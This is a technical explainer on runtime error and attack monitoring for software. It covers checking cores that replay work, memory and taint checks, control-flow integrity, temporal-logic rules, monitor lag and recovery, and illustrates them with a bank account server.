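|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ainsworth and Jones, 2018 | 12 tiny, added | 1.02 | 24% of main core's area | Simulator |
| MEEK | 4 small, added | 1.01–1.04 | 26% of main core's area | Programmable hardware |
| ParaVerser | 4 small, borrowed | 1.04 | 1,064 bytes per core | Simulator |
| FlexStep | 1 identical, borrowed | 1.01 | 2% of the four-core system's area | Programmable hardware |
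| PEEK | 4 small, added | 1.02–1.03 | 27% of main core's area | Programmable hardware |

FlexStep's figures look best partly because its main core is small and simple, so one checking core of the same kind can keep up with it. Its 2% figure also excludes the checking core.

Papadopoulos and colleagues, who did not design any of these systems, compared the 2018 scheme with full duplication and with running two copies of the program as threads on a single core. They tested all three methods on the same simulated core, and all three detected errors about equally well. The 2018 scheme was the fastest across all the test programs, while the two-thread method suited devices with little chip space.

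### Replay without new hardware

None of these designs is available in a processor that a bank could buy today. Parallaft (Zhang, Ainsworth and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in software on ordinary machines and doesn't need the program's source code.

Logging every load and store in software would be far too slow, so Parallaft gives each checker its own copy of the program's memory. At the start of a segment, it asks the operating system to duplicate the process. The two processes share each block of memory, called a page, until one of them writes to it, at which point the operating system copies that page. At the end of the segment, Parallaft compares the registers and a short fingerprint of every page that has changed.

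The checker has to stop at exactly the same point as the original. Parallaft identifies that point by the location of the last instruction and the number of branches executed so far. The location alone isn't enough, because a loop may pass it many times. It counts branches rather than instructions because most processors' instruction counters are slightly inaccurate, while many processors count branches reliably. Parallaft lets the checker run until it is a little short of the target, then pauses it each time it reaches the right location until the branch count also matches.

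Zhang and colleagues compared Parallaft with RAFT, an earlier system that runs the second copy on another fast core. RAFT's code isn't public, so they modified Parallaft to imitate it.

| | Parallaft, Apple M2 | RAFT, Apple M2 | Parallaft, Intel | RAFT, Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| Extra energy | 44% | 88% | 47% | 50% |
| Memory use compared with normal | 3.3 times | 1.95 times | — | — |

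On the Apple chip, Parallaft halved the extra energy without losing speed. On the Intel chip, it was slower than RAFT and saved very little energy. Intel's pages are a quarter of the size of Apple's, which adds to the work of copying, and its small cores can't run at a lower voltage than the fast ones.

To test detection, Zhang and colleagues flipped random bits in the checkers' registers. About 43% of the flips had no effect, and Parallaft detected all the others. But detection takes much longer than in hardware. A segment lasts about 1.4 seconds on the Apple chip, and the small cores run some programs at less than a quarter of the main core's speed, so Parallaft may not detect an error until several seconds after it occurs. Parallaft doesn't hold back the program's output until the check finishes, so the bank's server could already have paid out the cash.

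### Repeating only the operations on user data

*Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) saves work by repeating only part of the program. According to the paper, cloud applications usually have a *data path*, which reads and changes users' data, and a separate *control path*, which receives requests and passes them on. In Memcached, a widely used program that stores data in memory for quick access, the data path consists of short operations such as "get", "set" and "remove". The control path has more than 20 times as much code.

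Programmers mark each data operation and each type of user data, and a compiler adds the recording. Liu and colleagues adapted four applications, which took fewer than 20 lines of changes. In the account server, a programmer would mark the withdrawal function and the account data. Orthrus would then handle the bad subtraction as follows:

1. The withdrawal function reads version 7 of the account, which holds $500. It leaves that version unchanged and writes its result, $484, as version 8.
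2. When the function finishes, Orthrus adds an entry to the log that points to version 7, the amount of $80 and version 8. The entry also includes any results from the operating system, such as the time.
3. A scheduler sends the entry to a different core, preferably on the same processor, where a shared cache makes the data quick to reach.
4. The *validator*, a separate process, runs the withdrawal function again on version 7 and $80. It writes the result to its own private memory.
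5. The validator gets $420, compares it with version 8 and reports the corruption.

Because version 7 doesn't change, the server can create versions 9 and 10 in the meantime, and the validator can check log entries in any order. Orthrus deletes an old version once no unfinished check can need it.

The control path should carry data without changing it, so a checksum is enough there. Orthrus computes a checksum whenever an operation creates or updates a piece of user data, and verifies it when the data crosses between the two paths. These checksums add about 1% to the running time.

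#### Choosing what to validate

Orthrus starts by validating every operation. If log entries wait too long in the queue, it lowers the share that it validates until the delay is acceptable again. It chooses between operations using three pieces of information:

- **When it last validated the operation.** Operations that have gone unchecked for longest come first. Liu and colleagues reason that a defective core tends to fail repeatedly in the same function, so a function that has just passed several checks is less likely to fail next time.
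- **Which part of the program called it.** The same function may take a different route through its code depending on the caller, so Orthrus keeps a separate time for each pair of function and caller.
- **Which instructions it contains.** Functions that use fractional numbers or process several numbers at once get higher priority, because earlier studies found more errors in those instructions.

The first criterion is questionable. Vavelidou and colleagues' results suggest that a function can pass repeatedly and then fail because different instructions ran before it. Tracking callers helps, but it doesn't capture everything that affects a core's behaviour.

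#### What Orthrus costs and catches

The table compares Orthrus with a full replica, which repeats the whole program on another server. Phoenix processes large batches of data, and the other applications store and retrieve individual items.

| Application | Speed lost with Orthrus | Speed lost with a full replica | Average lag with Orthrus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memcached | 4% | 40% | 1.6 microseconds |
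| Masstree | 6% | 68% | 22.6 microseconds |
| LSMTree | 5% | 38% | 7.7 microseconds |
| Phoenix | 2% | 34% | 234 milliseconds |

Liu and colleagues also give Phoenix's average lag as 230 microseconds, but the longer figure is more plausible because a single Phoenix operation can take up to 240 milliseconds. Orthrus increased memory use by 25% on average, while the replica roughly doubled it. These speeds don't account for the validating cores, which could otherwise run something else.

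To measure detection, Liu and colleagues modified the compiled programs so that chosen instructions gave wrong results, following the types of error that Alibaba had reported. Orthrus caught 87% of the resulting corruptions with one validating core, 91% with two and 96% with four. Choosing operations at random with one core would have caught only about 62%, so the selection rules make a large difference. With one core, detection was lowest for Phoenix, at 78%, because its 16 threads produced more work than the core could check.

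Orthrus missed 60 of the 2,491 corruptions even with as many validating cores as the application used, while the full replica missed 19. Nearly all the corruptions that only the replica caught began in the control path. A checksum that confirms the data arrived intact can't detect an error that made the server call "get" when the customer had asked for "set".

The 87% figure probably overstates the chance of catching an error that happens only once. In Liu and colleagues' example, the fault is in the program's code and corrupts the result every time the instruction runs, so a sampling monitor has many chances to detect it.

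By default, Orthrus doesn't delay the application's replies. An optional safe mode holds results bound for a user until the validator has checked them. In Memcached, this mode delays "get" but not "set" or "remove", which don't return stored data.

### What repetition cannot check

Running the work again can miss race conditions as well as ordinary software bugs. If two threads each withdraw money after loading the same $500 balance, one withdrawal overwrites the other. ParaVerser's log records that both threads loaded 500, so the replays confirm that each subtraction was correct and miss the error. Replaying logged loads also allows ParaVerser to check programs with several threads. Parallaft doesn't log loads, so it can check only single-threaded programs.

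The second run also has to receive the same inputs as the first. If the withdrawal function records the time, a replay a few milliseconds later would get a different time and raise a false alarm. Designers avoid this by logging the first result and giving it to the second run, but then nothing checks that result. Liu and colleagues consider the gap small, since operating-system calls of this kind made up only 0.04% of the instructions in the applications they profiled. Values loaded from memory have the same weakness. If a balance has already been corrupted in memory, both runs will use the wrong number, so these systems rely on error-correcting codes to protect stored data.

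Some differences between runs are easy to overlook. On a chip with two kinds of core, an instruction that reads the core's type gives one result on the main core and another on the checker's, so Parallaft has to find and replace every such instruction. Operating systems also place a program's data at unpredictable addresses to defend against attackers, so Parallaft makes the checker use the same addresses as the original.

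Rounding makes language-model inference, the computation of a model's replies, hard to repeat exactly. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding another 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Such a difference can change which of two almost equally likely words comes next, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

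A monitor that repeats a request in a different batch and requires an identical reply will raise false alarms on healthy hardware. If it compares the underlying numbers and allows small differences, it will miss small errors like those Alibaba found in fractional numbers. An exact repeat needs either the same batch or software that always adds in the same order, which may be slower. AEGIS avoids the problem because training repeats each calculation on the same batch.

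## Checking the record against rules

A second run would only repeat software bugs and attacks, so to catch them the monitor needs rules for correct behaviour to check the record against. Some rules apply to almost every program, such as the rule against using memory the program hasn't reserved. Others, such as the bank's table of fees, apply to only one program.

### Memory checking

A program reserves a block of memory when it needs one and releases it afterwards. In languages such as C, a faulty program can write past the end of a block or go on using it after its release. The simplest memory check that Chen and colleagues ran on their log-based design keeps one mark for each byte. Reserving a block sets its marks to "accessible", releasing it clears them, and the monitor looks up the mark at every read and write. Suppose the account server reserves eight bytes for a balance, starting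 at address 1000:

| Event | Marks for 1000–1007 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve 1000–1007 | Accessible | — |
| Write to 1000 | Accessible | Pass |
| Write to 1008 | Accessible | Violation: the program never reserved 1008 |
| Release 1000–1007 | Not accessible | — |
| Read from 1000 | Not accessible | Violation: the program has released 1000 |

A second mark can show whether the program has set a byte. Programs often copy partly filled blocks of memory, so the monitor doesn't treat reading an unset byte as an error. It copies the mark along with the data and raises an alarm only if the program uses an unset byte as an address, in a decision or in a request to the operating system.

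AddressSanitizer, a widely used checking tool, keeps one byte of marks for every eight bytes of memory. To find the marks for an address, it divides the address by eight and adds a constant. It also places strips of forbidden memory, called *red zones*, around each block. Without them, a write just past the end of one customer's balance might land in the next customer's balance and pass the check, because that memory is accessible.

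*LiteRSan* (2025) describes two remaining gaps. A write that goes far enough past the end of a block lands beyond the red zone. When the program reserves released memory again, that memory is marked "accessible", so the marks no longer show that an old address is out of date. AddressSanitizer delays such reuse, but only for a while. Tools such as SoftBoundCETS close the first gap by storing, for each address the program holds, the limits of the block it belongs to.

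These checks are still too slow for most programs in service. *MallocSan* (2026) quotes an average overhead of 73% for AddressSanitizer and 72% for the latest SoftBoundCETS, though on different tests, while *LiteRSan* gives a typical slowdown of two to three times for AddressSanitizer. *Tech-ASan* (2025) reports a third less overhead than AddressSanitizer, because a quick comparison with a fixed value lets it skip most lookups. Intel once built checks of block limits, called MPX, into its processors. According to *PHMon*, by Delshadtehrani, Canakci and colleagues, programs using MPX ran up to four times slower, some older ones didn't run at all, and Linux and the main compilers dropped support.

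A different kind of mark can catch race conditions such as the overwritten withdrawal. Programs normally prevent these with locks, so the monitor marks each shared location with a list of the locks that have protected every access so far. Suppose thread 2 reads the balance while holding locks A and B, so the list is {A, B}. Thread 1 then writes the balance while holding only B, which shortens the list to {B}. If thread 2 now writes while holding only A, the list becomes empty and the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor raises this alarm even if the two withdrawals don't collide, so it can find a race that the probe effect would hide. It will also raise false alarms if the threads take turns by some means other than locks.

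### Tracking untrusted data

Memory checks ignore where a value came from. *Taint tracking* marks data from untrusted sources, such as the network, and follows the marks as the program copies and combines the data. In Chen and colleagues' version, the result of an instruction is tainted if any of its inputs is. The monitor raises an alarm only when the program puts tainted data to a forbidden use, such as deciding which instruction to run next:

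| Step | Event | Tainted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A message arrives from the network at address 2000 | 2000 |
| 2 | The server loads 2000 into register 1 | 2000, register 1 |
| 3 | It puts the constant 16 into register 2 | 2000, register 1 |
| 4 | It adds the two and puts the sum in register 3 | 2000, registers 1 and 3 |
| 5 | It stores register 3 at address 3000 | 2000, 3000, registers 1 and 3 |
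| 6 | It jumps to the instruction whose address is stored at 3000 | Violation |

An attacker who controls the address in step 6 controls what the server does next. Chen and colleagues' faster circuit would miss this attack because of the addition in step 4.

Deciding which uses of tainted data to forbid is harder than tracking the data. The amount of every withdrawal comes from a customer's message, so an account's balance is tainted after its first withdrawal. A rule against tainted balances would therefore flag nearly every account.

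Data can also influence a program without being copied. Suppose the server stores 1 if a message contains a certain letter and 0 if it doesn't. The sender controls the stored number, but neither constant came from the message, so the number carries no mark. The monitor could mark everything that depends on a decision based on marked data, but then the marks spread quickly. *DejaVuzz* (2025), which applies taint tracking to processor circuits, found that a leading method's rules only added marks, so more and more registers were marked until it was hard to pick out the flows that mattered.

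A tracker can also lose track of data inside library functions. *Mystra* (2026) describes a tracker that keeps its marks in a parallel "shadow" machine. It can follow data through a function whose inner steps are visible, but if some steps are hidden, someone has to write a rule for how marks pass from the function's inputs to its result. Without that rule, the tracker can lose track of the data. A tracker can also lack information when its work is moved to another core. *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking*, a survey of such designs, describes one that took its record from Arm's CoreSight. The trace contained too little information, so the designers had to instrument the program as well.

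### Control-flow checking

A monitor can also follow the path a program takes through its code. The idea grew out of watchdog timers, which raise an alarm if a program fails to reset them in time. By the 1980s, engineers had extended it to *watchdog processors*, small extra processors that check the behaviour of the main one. Majzik (1996), in *Concurrent Error Detection Using Watchdog Processors*, describes how they work. Before the program starts, the watchdog receives a graph of the program's blocks of instructions and the permitted moves between them. It then compares the blocks that actually run with the graph. For a withdrawal, the graph might be:

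| Block | What it does | Permitted next blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the request | B |
| B | Checks the login | C or E |
| C | Checks that the balance is high enough | D or E |
| D | Subtracts the amount and stores the new balance | F |
| E | Refuses the request | F |
| F | Replies to the customer | — |

A normal withdrawal follows the path A, B, C, D, F. If a fault or an attack makes the server go straight from A to D, the monitor finds no such move in the graph and raises an alarm. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an example in which a hardware trace of a login contains three unknown blocks and lacks the block that requests a second proof of identity.

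A 1988 survey, *Concurrent error detection using watchdog processors*, emphasises that a watchdog needs less hardware than a full copy of the processor and, like a copy, doesn't depend on predicting which faults will occur. But the watchdog misses errors in the data, such as the bad subtraction. Majzik compares fault-injection experiments on two kinds of processor. In an older design, 73% of the errors that had an effect disturbed the program's path, but in a simulated processor of a newer type, only 33% did. The experiments injected faults in different ways, which may explain part of the gap.

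Recent work mostly uses control-flow checking against attackers, who corrupt an address in memory to redirect a call or a return. Returns are easier to check because each has only one right destination. The monitor keeps its own list of return addresses, called a *shadow stack*. It adds an address at each call, then removes it at the matching return and compares the two. But a program handling an error may exit several functions at once, which leaves their addresses on the list. Kleftogiorgos and colleagues' monitor therefore searches further down the list for a match before it raises an alarm. In a standard set of tests, it caught all 154 return attacks that the in-line version caught.

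A call through a stored address may have several legitimate destinations. Hu, Qian and colleagues, in *Enforcing Unique Code Target Property for Control-Flow Integrity*, illustrate this with a short program that has five functions of the same type, A to E. It picks A, B or C according to whether the user's number is 0, 1 or 2, and stores the address of D for another purpose. For user 1, the correct choice is B, but different checks permit different functions:

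| What the check uses | Functions it permits |
|---|---|
| The type of function | A, B, C, D, E |
| The addresses the program has referred to so far | A, B, C, D |
| Every correct run the program could have | A, B, C |
| The path of this run | B, C |
| The path of this run and the user's number | B |

An attacker can redirect the call to any permitted function without raising an alarm. Hu and colleagues' system, µCFI, narrows the choice to one function by recording the user's number as well as the program's path. A monitor in a separate process uses both to work out the correct destination, and the program waits for the monitor before making any sensitive request to the operating system. In their tests, µCFI added about 10% to the running time.

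### When no core is idle

That 10% doesn't include the work the monitor does on its own core. In *Efficient Context-Sensitive CFI Enforcement through a Hardware Monitor*, Canakci, Delshadtehrani and colleagues (2020) measured µCFI on a single-core processor, where the program and the monitor have to take turns. In the worst case, the overhead was 652%, meaning the program took about 7.5 times as long to run. This shows how much of the monitor's work a second core can keep out of the measured overhead. In the cost model, a core that runs both sides has to do all the recording and checking, and µCFI's monitor also has to decode the processor's trace.

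Nearly all servers have more than one core, but on a busy server every core may be in use. Canakci and colleagues point out that programs with many threads, such as web browsers, can already occupy every core.

A modified version of µCFI replaces the trace with a hardware monitor that collects the program's path in a form that needs no decoding. On a single-core RISC-V prototype, the average overhead was 43% and the highest was 277%. The highest figure is not directly comparable with the original µCFI's, because the original relies on an Intel feature and the prototype is a different processor.

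PHMon, from the same group, needs no second core. Its programmable circuit matches each instruction against a set of rules and responds with simple arithmetic, a memory access or an interrupt. A shadow stack on PHMon added only 0.9% to the running time, and the circuit added 13.5% to the area of a small core. Delshadtehrani and colleagues acknowledge that PHMon supports a smaller range of checks than a general-purpose core would.

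### Rules about order in time

Control-flow checking uses the program's own code as the rule. If the programmer forgot to check the login before a transfer, the graph permits a transfer without one. The rule "no transfer before login" has to come from outside the program, and engineers often write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "previously" and "since" to ordinary logic:

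transfer → (not logout **since** login)

In words, if a transfer happens now, the customer must have logged in at some point and not logged out since.

Demir and Ulus (2026), in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, explain how to turn such a formula into a monitor. Each part of the formula becomes a small node that the monitor updates at every event. Most nodes depend only on the current event, but the "since" node also needs its own previous value. Call that value *x*, and let it start as false. At each event, the monitor computes

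new *x* = login or (not logout and old *x*)

and reports a violation if the event is a transfer and the new *x* is false. The result is a state machine with two states, logged in and logged out. For one customer of the bank, it runs as follows:

| Event | Old *x* | New *x* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | False | True | Pass |
| Transfer of $80 | True | True | Pass |
| Logout | True | False | Pass |
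| Transfer of $50 | False | False | Violation |

The monitor needs one bit of memory per customer, however long the record grows. A rule with a time limit needs more memory, because the monitor has to store the periods in which the condition will hold. If the login must fall within the last 600 steps, there can be up to 300 periods, half the number of steps, but they usually merge into a few.

A checker can decide at every event whether a rule about the past has been broken. It may never be able to decide this for a rule about the future, such as "every transfer eventually gets a receipt", because the receipt could still arrive. If the rule sets a deadline for the receipt, the checker can decide by the time the deadline passes.

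Demir and Ulus's tool, LoomRV, combines many rules into one monitor. If a second rule forbids changing an address before login, the two rules share the "since" node, and the monitor computes it once. LoomRV checked 30 rules over a record of a million steps in 0.71 seconds, or about 24 nanoseconds per rule and step. An earlier tool that ran a separate monitor for each rule took 4.66 seconds. Part of the gain came from a more compact memory layout, and part from reading the record once instead of 30 times. These times exclude producing the record, which is likely to take longer than checking it.

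*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies similar rules to logs of AI agents in simulated medical evacuations. Its monitor took microseconds per event and found violations at six of 32 time points. An independent tool given the same rules flagged the same six, which is good evidence that the monitor applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are the right ones. Two clauses that required a clearance never raised an alarm, because none of the simulated attacks omitted a clearance.

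### Splitting the checks among cores

Whether several cores can share a check depends on how much each verdict relies on earlier events.

| Check | What can run at the same time | What must stay in order |
|---|---|---|
| Calls, against a fixed list of destinations | All calls | Nothing, unless the list changes |
| Return addresses | Different threads | Calls and returns within a thread |
| Memory accesses | Accesses between changes to the marks | An access and the reservation or release of the same memory |
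| Untrusted data | Threads that share no data | A write and later reads of the same location |
| Login before transfer | Different customers | Each customer's events |

Untrusted data is especially hard to track because almost every mark depends on earlier ones. Suppose thread 1 stores untrusted data at address 3000 as its event 40, and thread 2 then reads it as its event 17. If each thread has its own monitor and the second monitor processes event 17 before the first processes event 40, the second will find address 3000 still marked clean and miss an attack that uses the data.

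*ParaLog*, by Vlachos, Goodstein and colleagues, extended the log-based design to deal with this. Its hardware uses the messages that keep the caches consistent to record the order of events in different threads. For example, it might attach the note "after thread 1, event 40" to thread 2's event 17. Each monitor publishes the number of the last event it has finished, so the second monitor can wait until the first has finished event 40. Releasing a block of memory may produce no such message, so ParaLog sends separate alerts for releases. In simulations of programs with eight threads, the average overhead was 51% for tracking untrusted data and 28% for checking memory. Running all the threads in turn on one core, the usual method at the time, was 5 to 126 times slower.

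Kleftogiorgos and colleagues instead used timestamps to keep their memory monitors synchronized on existing hardware. Two file-compression programs ran about 11 and 7 times slower than normal, and adding threads made no difference. They attribute this to the total number of messages, which grew with the number of threads.

### Where the rules come from

Someone has to supply the rules, and the monitor can't detect that one is missing. If nobody writes a rule for the $2 fee for withdrawals abroad, the server can omit the fee for years while every check passes. This is less of a problem for the memory rules, which hold for nearly any program, and for the control-flow graph, which a compiler can derive from the code. Rules about logins, fees and balances have to come from people who know the bank.

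Software can learn the rules from normal runs. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) reviews several tools that do this. Daikon looks for relations between values at points in the program, and might find that the new balance equals the old balance minus the amount. Perracotta looks for pairs of events that occur in a regular order, and Texada searches for any pattern the user can express as a temporal formula.

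These tools find regularities, which may not be requirements. Suppose the bank's app always shows customers their balance before they make a transfer. A tool may learn the rule "no transfer before viewing the balance", and the monitor will then raise a false alarm for every customer who uses a new app without that screen. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* tests for coincidence by shuffling the record, which destroys one kind of structure and keeps the rest. A rule that does just as well on the shuffled record is probably a by-product of how common the events are. The balance rule could still pass this test, because customers do see their balance first, even though nobody requires it.

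Existing mistakes also become part of the learned rules. If the server never charged the $2 fee during the normal runs, Daikon's rule about balances would fit the record. The monitor would therefore miss the bug, and it would raise an alarm once a programmer fixed it.

A monitor can also learn what is usual instead of relying on written rules. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* describes SecureCore, which uses a separate core to learn how probable different patterns of execution are in a healthy system. It treats a run as malicious if its probability falls below a threshold. This can catch an attack that nobody anticipated, but it may also flag a rare, legitimate job, such as calculating interest at the end of the year. Lowering the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more attacks through.

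Language models can now draft rules from written specifications. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a model wrote rules for parts of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. Of the 167 rules that reached a formal check against the original design, 71 qualified and 86 were false positives, all of which the check removed automatically. Many of the false positives came from the documentation and were not invented by the model, including 31 that came from a single contradiction between the documentation and the circuit. The bank has no trusted version of its server to test drafts against, so its engineers would have to review each rule before allowing it to block a payment.

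## Setting how late a check may come, and recovering from what it finds

A monitor can stop a bad payment only if it checks the payment before the money leaves the bank. Most monitors run behind the program, so the designer has to work out how far behind they can fall and which of the program's actions must wait for them.

### What determines the lag

An event has to reach the monitor, wait behind earlier events and then be checked. Delivery time and checking time are each roughly constant for events of a given kind. The wait varies much more, because it depends on how fast events have been arriving.

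Suppose the program produces *a* bytes of events per second, the monitor checks *s* bytes per second, and the buffer between them holds *B* bytes. If *a* is below *s*, the buffer stays almost empty. If *a* is above *s*, the backlog grows by *a* − *s* every second and fills the buffer after

*B*/(*a* − *s*) seconds.

If events arrive at 2.0 gigabytes a second and the monitor checks 1.5, a one-megabyte buffer fills in about 2 milliseconds. The next event then waits *B*/*s*, or about 0.67 milliseconds, while the monitor checks the megabyte of events ahead of it.

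A larger buffer lets the program run at full speed through a longer burst, but it lets the monitor fall further behind. A one-gigabyte buffer would take 2 seconds to fill, and the last event in it would wait 0.67 seconds. If no event may wait longer than *L*, the buffer should hold at most *sL* bytes. At these rates, a buffer of that size can absorb a burst lasting 3*L*.

The same calculation gives a rough figure for ParaLog, the log-based design for programs with several threads. Vlachos and colleagues simulated 1-gigahertz cores that completed at most one instruction per cycle. With the 51% average overhead of tracking untrusted data, clearing a full 64-kilobyte buffer of about 65,000 records would take at least about 0.1 milliseconds, and longer for programs that often wait for memory.

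### When the buffer is full

The designer can make the program wait, drop events or check fewer of them.

Making the program wait preserves the whole record. In the example above, the program would slow to the monitor's pace, three-quarters of its normal speed. That may be acceptable for a bank but not for a program with strict deadlines. According to Ac6's copy of the notes for Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, stalling a real-time application causes unexpected behaviour. The part that empties the buffer must also be able to work while the part that fills it is stuck, or the system won't recover by itself.

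Dropping events keeps the program running at full speed. In a discussion of logging in Java, Thomas (2024) questioned whether anyone needed this option, since stalls may be too rare to matter and a larger buffer can prevent them. A larger buffer works for short bursts, but it doesn't help if the monitor is too slow on average.

Lost events also do more harm in a monitor's record than in an ordinary log. If a login is lost, the monitor will raise a false alarm at the customer's next transfer, and if the bad subtraction is lost, it will miss the error. The monitor must therefore at least detect that an event is missing. *HerQules* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2021) describes a security monitor that can receive its events through an add-on card. The card cannot make the program wait, so it numbers the messages, and a gap in the numbers is grounds for ending the program. The designers chose a one-gigabyte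 buffer to make sure that no gaps occurred in practice.

Skipping some checks when the queue grows, as Orthrus does, avoids both the delay and the gaps in the record. The server should start with checks on events whose effects the bank could easily correct later. It might skip some checks on balance enquiries during a busy minute, but it should still check every payment.

### Waiting only before effects that can't be undone

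Like the account server, which can wait for its monitor only before it pays out money or confirms a balance, other programs can run ahead of their monitors until they are about to do something they can't undo, such as sending a network reply or writing to disk. Most monitoring schemes are versions of this arrangement that differ in when the program waits. It waits at every event under fully synchronous monitoring and never waits under fully asynchronous monitoring.

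A system call, which is a program's request to the operating system, is a convenient waiting point because a program normally has to make one to send a message or write a file. HerQules uses system calls in this way:

1. The program sends the monitor a message about each event that the rule covers, and keeps running.
2. Shortly before a system call, it sends a message announcing the call.
3. The operating system pauses the program when it makes the call.
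4. The monitor works through the messages in order. If it reaches the announcement without finding a violation, it signals the operating system to let the call proceed.

The early announcement lets the monitor catch up while the program is still entering the operating system. A hijacked program could forge one, but the monitor would reach the evidence of the hijacking before the forged announcement, as long as the attacker couldn't alter messages already sent. If no announcement arrives within a set time, the operating system can treat this as a violation and end the program.

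Chen, Lim and colleagues tested this arrangement with a check on the function addresses that a program stores in memory. Their fastest version, which used software to stand in for a proposed processor instruction, slowed standard benchmarks by a factor of 1.14 and the web server NGINX by 1.27. A web server would be expected to slow down more because it makes many system calls, but these figures also include the work of recording and don't show how much of the slowdown came from waiting. The prototype also waits at calls that only read data, and an improved version could skip many of those waits. With the existing add-on card, the average slowdown was a factor of 1.61.

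The length of each wait matters as much as the number of waits. Suppose a program makes 1,000 system calls for every second of its own work. Waiting 200 nanoseconds at each call, about FireGuard's typical lag for memory checks, would add 0.2 milliseconds to that second. Waiting 2 milliseconds, about SIDECAR's lag, would add 2 seconds and triple the running time, unless the designers found a way to deliver the last few events sooner.

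Waiting at system calls doesn't contain every effect, because one program can pass a wrong balance to another through shared memory without making a system call. HerQules also excludes rules about keeping data secret, because a program could leak the data before the monitor finished checking.

A designer who knows the rule can choose more precisely where the program should wait. One of Cassar and Francalanza's rules for the web server Yaws is used to classify a request as malicious or not from its six headers, the lines of information sent with it. No verdict is possible before the sixth header, so their hybrid monitor lets the server continue through the first five and makes it wait at the sixth. When the server waited at every event, the overhead on response times was on average 30% higher than with asynchronous monitoring. With the hybrid monitor, it was about 15% higher.

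Where a program waits for a check can also depend on how dangerous its system call is. *DMON* (2019) describes a system that runs different versions of a program on separate machines and compares their system calls. For moderately sensitive calls, the program can run ahead of the comparison. The system doesn't compare calls that only give another program a turn on the processor.

### Holding back the output instead of the program

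The server doesn't always have to stop at a waiting point. *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware* (Nightingale, Peek and colleagues, 2008) describes Speck, which holds back a program's output while letting the program carry on. Speck copies the program every 25 to 50 milliseconds. Each copy repeats one stretch of the original's work on another core with the security checks switched on, while the original moves on to the next stretch. The operating system buffers any message the original sends until the checks it depends on have passed. A bank customer would still wait for the reply, but the server could deal with other customers during the delay.

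Speck doesn't need to hold back most writes to files, because the operating system keeps an undo log for each file and process. When the program writes to a file before its checks have finished, the file becomes dependent on those checks, as does any other program the data reach. If a check fails, the operating system rolls back everything that depended on it. If the system can neither track an effect nor hold it in a buffer, it makes the program wait.

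Nightingale and colleagues tested three checks. Compared with stopping the program for each check, they ran 1.6 to 4 times as fast on a four-core machine and 2 to 7.5 times as fast on an eight-core machine. These are gains over a slow way of checking, so monitored programs could still be much slower than unmonitored ones. Shorter stretches mean more time spent copying, but longer ones are more likely to contain a call at which the program has to wait. Speck can't handle programs whose threads share memory on several cores, which rules out many servers.

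### Choosing a response

Once the monitor has found an error, the possible responses range from sending an operator a message to doing a full rollback. These responses need very different amounts of information.

| Response | Effect on the account server | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Staff investigate while the server keeps running | The values involved, the time and the core |
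| Isolate | The bank freezes one account or stops using one core | Which account or core the error involved |
| Stop | The operating system ends the server program | Only the event that broke the rule |
| Restart | A fresh copy of the server takes over | The requests that the old copy hadn't finished |
| Roll back and repeat | The server returns to an earlier state and does the work again | A sound earlier state, every request since then, and every reply already sent |

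An alert suits a rule that often raises false alarms, since each one takes only a few minutes of someone's time, but an alert doesn't stop a real error from spreading. *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems* (2017) argues that effective correction depends on detecting a violation before the faulty component can proceed, so a monitor that corrects errors needs some way to make the program wait.

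Stopping the program is the safest response to an attack. HerQules does this by default, and also stops the program if the monitor ends unexpectedly. But every customer then loses service. A rule that often raises false alarms would do more damage this way than most of the errors it caught, and an attacker who learned how to trigger the rule could shut down the bank at will.

Restarting clears wrong values out of memory, but if the server has already saved the balance of $484 to disk, the new copy will load it again. Restarts work best for small components that hold little data. Yaws gives each connection its own process, and another process keeps the information needed to restart it after a crash. Large components take longer to restart. In *Practical Dependable Systems with OS/Hypervisor Support*, Zhou (2020) says that booting a new hypervisor, the software that lets several operating systems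 share a machine, takes unacceptably long after a passing fault.

Rolling back and repeating the work can correct the result only if the cause has gone away or the second run avoids it. It works for a passing hardware fault, and for a permanent one if the second run uses a different core. A software bug will usually produce the same wrong balance again, so after a second failure the server should refuse the request and call a programmer. Repeating an attacker's request would let the attacker in again. Speck therefore undoes what a compromised program did to files and other processes but ends the program itself, so it never needs a checkpoint of that program.

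### How an error gets into the checkpoints

Suppose the account server saves a checkpoint every 10 milliseconds and the lag can reach 25 milliseconds. The server holds back cash and confirmations until the monitor has caught up, but it updates balances inside the bank without waiting. Account A starts with $500 and account B with $100.

| Time (ms) | Event | A | B | Correct A | Correct B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
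| 10 | The server saves a checkpoint | $500 | $100 | $500 | $100 |
| 12 | A's owner withdraws $80, and a faulty core gets the subtraction wrong | $484 | $100 | $420 | $100 |
| 18 | A's owner transfers $450 to B | $34 | $550 | $420 | $100 |
| 20 | The server saves a checkpoint | $34 | $550 | $420 | $100 |
| 30 | The server saves a checkpoint | $34 | $550 | $420 | $100 |
| 37 | The monitor reports the bad subtraction | $34 | $550 | $420 | $100 |

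The server should have refused the transfer, because the account held only $420. It relied on the wrong balance and allowed the transfer, which spread the error to account B. A check of the transfer alone would pass, because the server did both calculations correctly. If B's owner had sent some of the money to a third account at the bank before the 37th millisecond, the error would have spread there too.

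The two newest checkpoints contain the error, so the server must restore the one saved before the bad subtraction. In general, if the longest lag is *L* milliseconds and the server saves a checkpoint every *C* milliseconds, it may have to go back as far as *L* + *C* milliseconds. It must keep *L*/*C* checkpoints, rounded up, plus one. With a lag of 25 milliseconds and a checkpoint every 10, it needs four.

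A more flexible rule is to keep the newest checkpoint for which all earlier events have passed the monitor's checks, along with everything saved since. The server can then delete older checkpoints as the monitor advances, without guessing how far the monitor might fall behind.

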